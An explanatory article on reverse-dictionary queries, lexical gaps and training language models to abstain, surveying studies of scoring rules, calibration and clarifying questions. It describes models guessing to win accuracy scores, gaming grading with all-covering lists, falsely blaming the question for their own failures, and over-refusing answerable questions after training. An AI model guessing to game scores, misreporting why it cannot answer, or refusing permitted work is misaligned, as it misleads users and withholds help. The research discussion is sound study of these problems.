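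The third solution is a near-equivalent with a note about the difference. English "sad" can correspond to Korean *sŭlpŭta* or *sŏrŏpta*, which differ subtly, and *pukkŭrŏpta* can mean either "shy" or "shameful". A near-equivalent reads more naturally than a paraphrase, but it is misleading without the note. According to *Discovering Lexical Gaps*, large multilingual databases often match a language-specific word to a loose translation without marking the gap.

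Finally, the editor can propose a new word. This gives readers a short term to use, but other people won't understand it unless it catches on, so the new word needs a label like the ones in IATE.

### One description, several honest answers

Suppose an editor receives the description "a parent whose child has died". In ISO's terms, the broader concept is a parent, and the distinguishing characteristic is the death of a child. This rules out "orphan", whose broader concept is a child, and "widow", whose broader concept is a wife. Chinese *shīdú* comes closer but applies only to parents who have lost an only child, whereas the phrase "bereaved parent" fits the description.

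"Vilomah" also fits, and people have used it since 2009, longer than the five or ten years Brewster mentions. But its known users are mostly groups of bereaved parents, and some of the evidence is organisations' names or articles that explain the word. It would probably fail Merriam-Webster's test of widespread use, though it might well pass Wiktionary's. IATE mostly excludes everyday vocabulary, but an editor who followed its rules would mark the word as proposed and note that it is new.

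The editor could therefore answer: "English has no established single word for this. The usual phrase is 'bereaved parent'. Karla Holloway proposed 'vilomah' in 2009, and some bereaved parents use it, but most people won't know it."

Other descriptions call for other kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Example | What the user also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Established word | "aglet" | Usually nothing |
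| Several near-synonyms | "talkative", "garrulous" | How they differ |
| Old, rare or regional word | "overmorrow", "pung" | When or where people use it |
| Established phrase | "bereaved parent" | That it isn't a single word, if the user asked for one |
| Near-equivalent | "sad" for *sŏrŏpta* | What it leaves out or adds |
| Loanword | *han* | The language and the meaning |
| Proposed word | "vilomah" | Who proposed it, and that few people know it |
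| No established word | A parent whose child has died | Which language the claim covers |

The table leaves out "I don't know" because a dictionary has no entry for a word its editors failed to find. The editors can keep looking until the next edition, and readers never learn that they haven't found one. A chatbot has to reply straight away, often without having searched any source, so it needs to be able to say "I don't know", which lexicographers usually don't have to do.

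## What does training models to abstain achieve so far?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" much more often. The model then gives far fewer wrong answers, but it usually also withholds some answers it would have got right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from trivia and maths questions, so any conclusion about reverse queries is an inference.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

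Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing because the main tests reward it. Most of these tests, like the reverse dictionary tests, give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours the versions that guess. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

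In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Going by these totals, only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

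The 2025 paper also gives a reason to expect errors on rare words even without these tests. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated and that the facts follow no pattern. The name of an obscure object can be nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, so a model is likely to make mistakes with a word that appears only once in its training text.

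### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a threshold t, the tester sets L = t/(1 − t). Then 1 + L = 1/(1 − t), so L/(1 + L) = t.

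For t = 0.75, the loss is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right about "aglet" can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints the loss at this threshold as 2, which must be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

The rule only helps if the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. If it estimates a 90% chance, answering should gain 0.6 points on average. But if the real chance is 60%, answering loses 0.6 points on average.

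Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess freely on a quiz and abstain when mistakes matter more. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When each error lost 1 point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

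A simple check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 without any training when a wrong answer lost 1 point. The model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. But when the prompt didn't state a rule, the same check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Some laboratories have started to report scores that penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5.

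A model can be highly accurate and still guess often. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy any model had reached on it. But when the model didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to the other 43% of the questions, it answered about 38% of all the questions incorrectly. It would then average about 0.19 points per question if each wrong answer lost 1 point, and about −0.57 if each lost 3.

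### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on examples of abstention. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model, answer each question in a large trivia set ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one as the training answer. Otherwise, they used a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce these answers.

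The fine-tuned model declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer, but it also declined some that it could. The labels probably explain part of this, because the model learned to refuse even questions it had answered correctly nine times out of ten. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser rule for a similar method, labelling a question "I don't know" only if all 256 attempts were wrong. A model that came up with "aglet" in three attempts out of ten would be trained to refuse under the strict rule and to say "aglet" under the loose one.

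Neither rule distinguishes words the model has never stored from words it has stored but fails to recall, like those Calderon and colleagues found. Strict labels would teach a model to stop trying to recall words it has stored, even though more thinking might have recovered them.

### Training on preferences

Cheng and colleagues reduced the unnecessary refusals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They first fine-tuned the model on half of their data, then sampled its answers to the other half. When the model knew the answer to a question, they marked its correct answer as preferred over "I don't know", and otherwise they marked "I don't know" as preferred over its wrong answer.

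Half of this method shows the model that a refusal can be a mistake, which fine-tuning alone never does. But DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to write the refusal sentence properly, so the researchers combined it with some ordinary fine-tuning. Across their methods, the model gave a right answer or a justified refusal on up to 79% of the test questions.

The same study also put a confidence level in the prompt and fine-tuned the model on labels made with the matching rule. Users could then change the level to make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. In a reverse lookup, a crossword solver might want guesses, but someone translating a contract would not.

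### Reinforcement learning with three rewards

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. With four attempts at naming the tip of a shoelace, this might work as follows:

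| Attempts | Rewards | Average | "I don't know" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "eyelet", "grommet", "ferrule", "I don't know" | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.75 | More likely |
| "aglet", "aglet", "eyelet", "I don't know" | 1, 1, −1, 0 | 0.25 | Less likely |

The researchers also tested a version that gave abstaining the same −1 as an error. All four answers in the first row would then get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. In the second row, "I don't know" would score no better than a wrong answer. Abstention quickly fell to almost zero.

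The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a search engine, averaged over four question sets. The abstention column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
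| Reinforcement learning, two rewards | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Fine-tuning with "I don't know" answers removed most of the errors, but also more than half of the right answers. Reinforcement learning with three rewards left only slightly more errors and kept nearly twice as many right answers. Compared with the version that almost always answered, it gave 10 fewer right answers and about 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Llama 3.1 8B lost even fewer right answers, going from 32.1% without training to 31.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

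*TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at a 0.5 chance of being correct, whatever the question. The paper proposes varying the reward for abstaining with the model's success on the question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

### When the penalty stops a model from answering

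A larger penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering altogether, though it should make the model answer only the questions it is surest of. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school maths problems with an "I don't know" option. At the start, 70.1% of the answers it gave were right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points, per wrong answer.

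With a loss 1.25 times the break-even level, answering is better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 75%. The model passed that threshold within 40 training steps and continued to answer 94% of the problems. With a loss four times the break-even level, the threshold was 90%, but the model's accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in another. It stopped answering within 80 steps, presumably even on problems it could solve reliably.

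*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. It treats the model's probability of answering as σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a score that changes during training. The effect of training on v is proportional to the slope of this curve, σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. If answering loses points on average, v falls, and a drop from 50% to 1% makes the training signal that could bring answers back about 25 times weaker. Developers usually add a pull towards the original model to prevent large changes, but this pull weakens in the same way.

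Vocabulary may be more prone to this than maths. With practice, a model can get good enough at arithmetic for answering to be worthwhile again, but practising other words can't teach it a word it never learned.

Training can also fail in the opposite way, when the model never abstains and so has no abstentions to compare with its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that under their scoring rule a higher threshold then lowers the reward of every answer by the same amount. The differences between answers don't change, so the model learns nothing about the higher stakes.

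### Training a second component to check the answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a separate *selector*, which predicts the chance that an answer is right. The system shows the answer only if that chance exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B to 2,000 trivia questions. Their baseline was the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted for overconfidence.

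On average across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of new questions from the same source, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The baseline showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. None of the four reinforcement learning variants was consistently better than the others, and only one had an average score above zero. In an earlier round of experiments, training with a penalty did better than training on right and wrong answers alone for all three models on both sets of questions, but the penalty-trained models scored above zero in only one of those six cases.

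These results are less encouraging than those of Wei and colleagues, who used different data and had a language model judge correctness. Terven's team trained on only 504 questions and required exact matches, so a different setup might have worked better.

The selector also did badly on a second set of questions, where 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. Always abstaining would have scored higher. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research in which abstention learned through fine-tuning carried over poorly to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues reported good results on unfamiliar question sets, but none of these studies tested words and definitions. A developer who wants a model to abstain on reverse queries probably shouldn't rely on training on trivia alone.

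### What AbstentionBench measures

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, grouped into six kinds. The reverse queries in this table are invented to show where such questions might fit:

| Kind | Why the model should abstain | A similar reverse query |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | What did its builders call Stonehenge? |
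| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | What is the word for a parent whose child has died? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | What is this month's slang for "tired"? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | What is the loveliest word for rain? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | What is this tool called? (The description omits its use.) |
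| Underspecified intent | The request itself is unclear | What is the word for a feeling about the past? |

The descriptions of the 20 datasets mention neither reverse queries nor lexical gaps. The benchmark's labels depend on whether a question has an answer, so a model that could not recall "aglet" and honestly said "I don't know" would be marked wrong. PhantomBench covers non-existent words, but its questions are about their meanings.

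The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all of which newer models have since replaced. They mainly measured how often each model abstained when it should have. This rate ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions that left out details. Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones.

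Reasoning training made abstention worse. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, did so 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention declined even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

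In tests of another family of models, Tülu 3, fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, but a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. This fits the argument about incentives, because a reward for correctness alone gives a model no credit for abstaining. For reverse queries, reasoning might therefore help a model recall "aglet", as it helped with the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but make it less likely to answer that English has no word for a bereaved parent.

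Instructions can offset some of the damage. A prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

### Three claims under one label

In a reverse lookup, a reply that doesn't give a single word can make one of three quite different claims:

| Reply | What it describes | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
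| "I don't know the word." | The model's knowledge | Look elsewhere |
| "There is no established word." | The language | Use a phrase or coin a word |
| "Several words fit." | The match between description and vocabulary | Compare them or add a detail |

When a user asks for a word for a parent whose child has died, "there is no established word" is much more useful than "I don't know", which leaves the user searching. A model that says "several words fit" and then lists "talkative", "loquacious" and "garrulous" with their differences has answered the question rather than abstaining.

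Most grading ignores these distinctions. The automatic judge in *AbstentionBench* records only whether a reply abstains. Under the judge's instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a reply counts as abstention whether the answer is unknown to everyone or only to the model.

When developers use such a label in training, a model can make a false claim about the language without being penalized. Suppose it says that English has no word for the tip of a shoelace, and the grader counts this as abstaining. Under the three rewards in *TruthRL*, the model gets 0, whereas the wrong answer "eyelet" would get −1. Training could then teach the model to deny that a word exists whenever it can't find one. If the user asks for a word for a bereaved parent, the same denial is correct but also gets 0.

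Some evidence suggests that models already attribute their own limits to the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose answer was always "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. When the researchers asked why, the models' explanations cited the problem in 94.6% to 100% of cases and almost never the models' own ability. Yet without the extra option, the models got about 66% of the same problems right.

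A 66% success rate isn't high when guessing gives 50%, and under a threshold of 0.75 the model would be right to abstain on these problems, though Ling and colleagues treat the abstentions as unjustified. In logic tests of this kind, "unknown" can also be an answer, meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, so some of the apparent abstentions may have been wrong answers. Either way, the explanation was false, because every problem had a solution. The equivalent mistake in a reverse lookup is to tell someone that a word doesn't exist because the model has failed to find it.

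Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do more than answer rightly, answer wrongly or say "I don't know", since it can also hedge or ask a question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) goes some way beyond these three categories by rewarding explanations. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" alone earns 0.3 points, or 1 point with a correct explanation of what is missing. But on an answerable question, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model that had forgotten "aglet" would therefore score better by inventing a word than by admitting it didn't know.

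## What should training reward when several words fit, or none does?

A good reply to a reverse query may be a list of near-synonyms, a phrase, or a statement that the model knows of no established word. Developers who want such replies have to decide how much to reward each, and the obvious scoring rules have loopholes.

### Six kinds of reply

| Reply | Situation it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
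| One term | Exactly one word fits | "Aglet" |
| Short list with the differences | Several near-synonyms fit | "Talkative", or "garrulous" if the talk is tedious |
| Phrase | The single word is foreign or rare | "The day after tomorrow" ("overmorrow" is archaic) |
| Statement that the model knows of no established word | Lexical gap | "I don't know of an established English word for a parent whose child has died" |
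| Labelled coinage | Lexical gap, if the user wants a new word | "You could coin 'sonnower', but nobody uses it yet" |
| Question back | The description is faulty or too vague | "Do you mean the tip of the lace or the rim of the hole?" |

The model has to reply without knowing for certain whether a fitting word exists. "I don't know of an established word" is honest both when no such word exists and when the model fails to recall one, but training should give that reply full credit in the first case and much less in the second.

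### An answer that covers every case

Suppose a model has three candidates for a description. The target is word A with probability 0.45, B with 0.15 and C with 0.10. With probability 0.30, no established word exists. Under the threshold rule with t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If a list counts as right whenever it includes the true case, the expected scores are:

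| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| "There is no established word" | 0.30 | −1.8 |
| "A, B or C" | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 |
| "A, B or C, or there may be no established word" | 1.00 | 1 |

The first score is 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2. The last reply always earns the full point because it can't be wrong. If lists carry no penalty, a model can win on every question with a reply that is of little use to the user, by listing a page of thesaurus entries and adding that there may be no word at all.

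An obvious fix, dividing the credit by the number of cases listed, would reward guessing again. "A" would earn 0.45 points on average, and the list of all four cases would earn 0.25. The expected credit for a list is the average of its members' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them, so a single best guess always earns at least as much as a list.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used both rules, each for a different type of question. Their model gave up to five interpretations of a question and answered each one. If a training question had several right answers, the reward was the share of them that the model found. If it had one, the reward was the credit for that answer divided by the number of answers given.

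They tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. For ambiguous questions about a passage, the trained model found 78.1% of the right answers, compared with 62.3% when the researchers only prompted it to look for several interpretations. For questions with one right answer, it included that answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of everything it listed was right. The training may have encouraged long lists, because three-quarters of the examples were ambiguous. On a second task, writing database queries, 74.7% of its answers to unambiguous questions were right. The researchers could check those answers exactly by running the queries, whereas for the passages they rewarded overlapping words.

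Some training examples accepted "Unknown" as an answer, and the model learned to add "The question is ambiguous" and "Unknown" more often than necessary. A model trained on many lexical gaps could similarly start adding "there may be no established word" to every answer.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

Another remedy is to have the model state a probability for each case and to grade those probabilities with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting the true case as 1 and the others as 0.

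If the model outputs its four probabilities and the target is A, the loss is 0.55² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.425. The loss is 1.025 if the target is B, 1.125 if it is C, and 0.725 if no word exists. The probability-weighted average of these losses is 0.675. A model that assigns 100% to A has a loss of 0 if A is right and 1² + 1² = 2 otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.55 × 2 = 1.10. Assigning 25% to each case, the closest equivalent to covering everything, always gives a loss of 0.75.

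A model minimizes its expected loss under this score by stating its probabilities honestly. If the true probabilities are p and the model states q, its expected loss rises by the sum of (q − p)² over all cases. Stating certainty about A raises the expected loss by 0.425, from 0.675 to 1.10. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The Brier score alone doesn't reward finding the right word, though. When a model gives one answer with one probability, it can avoid any loss by naming a word it knows is wrong and giving it 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtracted the Brier score from a point for being right:

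reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Naming A at 45% earns 0.2025 on average, and "there is no established word" at 30% earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues proved that the best strategy is always to give the most likely answer with its true probability.

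Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Naming A with a calibrated confidence of 45% would then score 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24 on average, while inventing a word and giving it 0% would score 0, so training would favour the invented word.

The Brier version has a smaller problem of the same kind. A model that names a word and reports its true probability of being right, p, earns p² on average, which is never negative. If "I don't know" earns 0, naming a word with a 2% chance of being right earns slightly more. Rewarding abstention with 0.5625, the square of 0.75, would restore the earlier threshold, but even small fixed rewards for abstention can distort training.

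Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, often with one or both paragraphs missing. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After training on correctness alone, the gap was 0.37 and accuracy was 63.0%. With the Brier term, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, including trivia, the Brier term reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21, but confidence that is off by 21 points on average is still too unreliable to use for telling someone whether a word exists.

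Prompting can also help. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list the possible answers, add "None of the above", and give probabilities that sum to 1. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration gap was 0.277 when it stated its confidence in one answer and 0.100 when it gave the full list. Without "None of the above", the gap rose to 0.126. The option mattered more for the small Qwen3-4B, whose gap rose from 0.331 to 0.501 without it. However, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the method made Qwen3-4B's calibration worse on a set of olympiad problems.

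For a reverse query, "None of the above" can mean either that the right word exists but isn't among the candidates, or that no established word exists. The example with A, B and C leaves out the first case, but a real model can rarely rule that case out, so it should give separate probabilities to "a word I haven't listed" and "no established word".

### When several words are right

The four probabilities add up to 1 because the example assumes one intended target. But "talkative", "loquacious", "garrulous" and "voluble" may all be acceptable words for a person who talks a great deal. If the answer key names only one of them, a model that gives each word 25% loses 0.75, as if it hardly knew the vocabulary. It makes more sense to ask for a separate probability that each word is acceptable, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives each word 90% and all four are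 acceptable, the loss is 0.01 per word.

Common measures of confidence also become unreliable when several answers are right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compared factual questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% with one right answer to 61.7% with six, but a confidence score based on agreement among repeated answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. In their illustration, a model asked 20 times to name a headache drug is right 18 times, but the score drops to 0.3 because the right answers are split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen.

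When the researchers showed the model its answer alongside other candidates and asked whether the answer was true, its confidence stayed at about 88% however many right answers there were. Judging the answer separately avoided the drop in confidence, but 88% is far above the model's accuracy.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the measure of correct diagnoses per list was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. A user who asks for a word and reads only the first one listed could likewise get a worse answer.

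On difficult questions with a single right answer, the three confidences still tended to add up to 1, even though the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. A model that did this would leave almost no probability for "no established word". Always giving three answers is also a problem. At least two of the three answers to the shoelace question would be wrong, so a model for reverse queries has to learn when to give only one.

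### Asking the user first

When a user asks for "a word for a feeling about the past", only they can supply the missing detail, but models rarely ask for it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also wrongly called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, the models usually answered over 95% of the time, and even the Claude models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Rewarding models for asking whenever they suspect ambiguity would therefore produce many needless questions, because they so often suspect it in clear ones.

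*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous trivia questions from a simulated user. Telling the model to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it then asked too readily. The average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. A more specific prompt, written after reviewing 600 conversations, produced conversations free of wrong assumptions and needless questions 39.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% with no instructions and 24.6% with the instruction to ask.

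*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected value of asking with that of answering straight away. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and "nostalgia" has a 40% chance of being the word the user wants. A clarifying detail would raise the model's chance of success to 90%, but the user's effort in giving it takes off 0.1 points. Asking is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 for answering straight away.

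Answering first becomes better if the user can reply "no, more like regret". The model then succeeds at once 40% of the time and otherwise gets the same detail with the same 0.1 penalty, for a total of 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.88. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, only the method based on this comparison reduced the total number of questions and corrections when users could correct the model.

A clarifying question is useful only if the user has the missing information. The user can't tell the model whether English has a word for a bereaved parent, and describing the shoelace in more detail won't help a model that never learned "aglet".

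### Building the training questions

To decide what to reward, developers need questions for which they know the right kind of reply. Verified lexical gaps would supply some. A developer could take a Korean emotion word that bilingual speakers have found to have no English equivalent, describe its meaning, and ask for a single English word. However, *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* tested only 19 such Korean adjectives. It also discusses research on family relationships, where gaps are easier to verify because the concepts form a clear hierarchy. For example, English has "aunt" but no single word for a father's sister. Famous untranslatable words are risky choices because languages borrow them. English dictionaries now list the German word "schadenfreude", for example.

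Training on descriptions that fit several near-synonyms would teach the model to give lists. Some descriptions should include a detail that narrows the choice, such as that the talk is tedious, so that the model also learns when one word is enough.

Words newer than the model's training data are useful for teaching "I don't know". The model would be wrong to say that no word exists, but it has probably never seen the right one. Kim and colleagues dated their Korean words and compared the dates with the end of each model's training data. The commercial models defined 34.7% of the older words on average but only 11.1% of the newer ones. The dates aren't exact, because a word may circulate before anyone finds it in writing. A person who checked 100 entries found earlier uses for 16 of them, and the researchers then searched more deeply. Developers should therefore still reward a model that names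 a supposedly unseen word. They should also avoid multiple choice, because even when models couldn't define a word, they picked it correctly from four options to complete a sentence 85.9% of the time.

The training also needs plenty of questions with an ordinary answer, or the model may learn to refuse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions led one search model to refuse 52.2% of the time. A fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing raised the rate to 99.9%. A model that had already been trained on examples did not learn from the unanswerable questions and stayed overconfident. Adding answerable questions may therefore not be enough.

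In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), a refusal earns 1 point on an unanswerable question and nothing on an answerable one, which removes the incentive to refuse everything. But a wrong answer to an answerable question also earns nothing, so a model that can't recall "aglet" scores no better by refusing than by guessing wrong. *Abstain-R1* used roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its first round of fine-tuning, to avoid biasing the model towards answering or refusing.

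Even training that appears to work can make a model decline the wrong questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain and found that they gained correct abstentions mainly by attempting fewer answerable questions. One small model abstained on 395 answerable questions. Other models answered 65.7% of these correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the declined questions weren't much harder than average for them. They may have been harder for the small model, which got only 43.2% of them right before this training.

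Pairs of similar questions would make such mistakes easier to detect. For example, English has an established word for "a woman whose husband has died" but not for "a mother whose child has died". If all the training questions about death described lexical gaps, a model could learn to deny that a word exists whenever a description mentions death, and would fail to give "widow".

### Checking the word and its meaning separately

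An automatic grader should check separately whether people use a proposed word and whether its meaning fits the description.

The grader can check whether a word exists by searching dictionaries and large collections of text. This check misses some real words and can wrongly accept a misspelling or a surname. Looking for evidence that the word is used with the proposed meaning is more reliable, but harder to automate than counting matches.

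The grader can check whether a word fits by giving it alone to a second model, asking for all its meanings, and comparing them with the user's description. The second model must not see the description or the first model's explanation, because it could repeat them. If the user described the tip of a shoelace and the first model answered "eyelet", the second model would define the word as a small hole for a lace, which doesn't match.

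Researchers have used similar checks on other tasks. *InterrogateLLM* (2024) has models reconstruct a question from an answer so that a program can compare the reconstruction with the original. *RCOT* (2023) does this with maths problems, and the comparison exposes conditions that the solution overlooked or made up. For a reverse query, a detailed comparison would show that "pancake" leaves out part of "a small very thin pancake". *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) uses reconstruction as a training reward for search agents, and hides the names in their search queries so that the original question can't leak through.

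The two checks fail in different places:

| Description | Answer | Do people use the word? | Does the new definition match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of a shoelace | "aglet" | Yes | Only if the second model knows the word |
| Tip of a shoelace | "eyelet" | Yes | No |
| Relating to the doer of an action | "actorive" | No | Probably, because its parts suggest the meaning |
| Very noisy | "noisome" | Yes | Possibly, although the word means foul-smelling |

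"Noisome" is the hardest of these errors to catch because it can pass both checks. It is a real word, and a second model might wrongly define it as "noisy" because of its spelling. This is more likely if the same model does both steps, since it may repeat its own mistake. A dictionary definition is safer where one exists. The re-definition check is then needed only for words too new or rare for dictionaries, which are also the words the second model is least likely to define correctly.

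The comparison of meanings can also fail. A loose comparison would accept "orphan" for a bereaved parent, and a strict one would reject a good synonym because the user described the meaning imprecisely. Asking a model whether the answer looks right may not be enough without the reconstruction. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) tested both kinds of check on explanations of students' errors. Some explanations that a model judged realistic didn't lead to the error they were supposed to explain, so the paper recommends using both checks.

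Neither check works for the reply "there is no established word", because there is no word to look up. Developers can safely reward that reply only on questions where people have verified that no established word exists. When a reply coins a word, the grader should check that the word is presented as new and doesn't already mean something else.

### The case for a direct guess

This caution could make a chatbot tiresome to use. Someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state often needs only to see the word, and can quickly dismiss a wrong one. People also tend to act on a reasonable guess. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied conversations in which one person, the architect, gave building instructions to another, the builder. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on what they assumed the architect meant.

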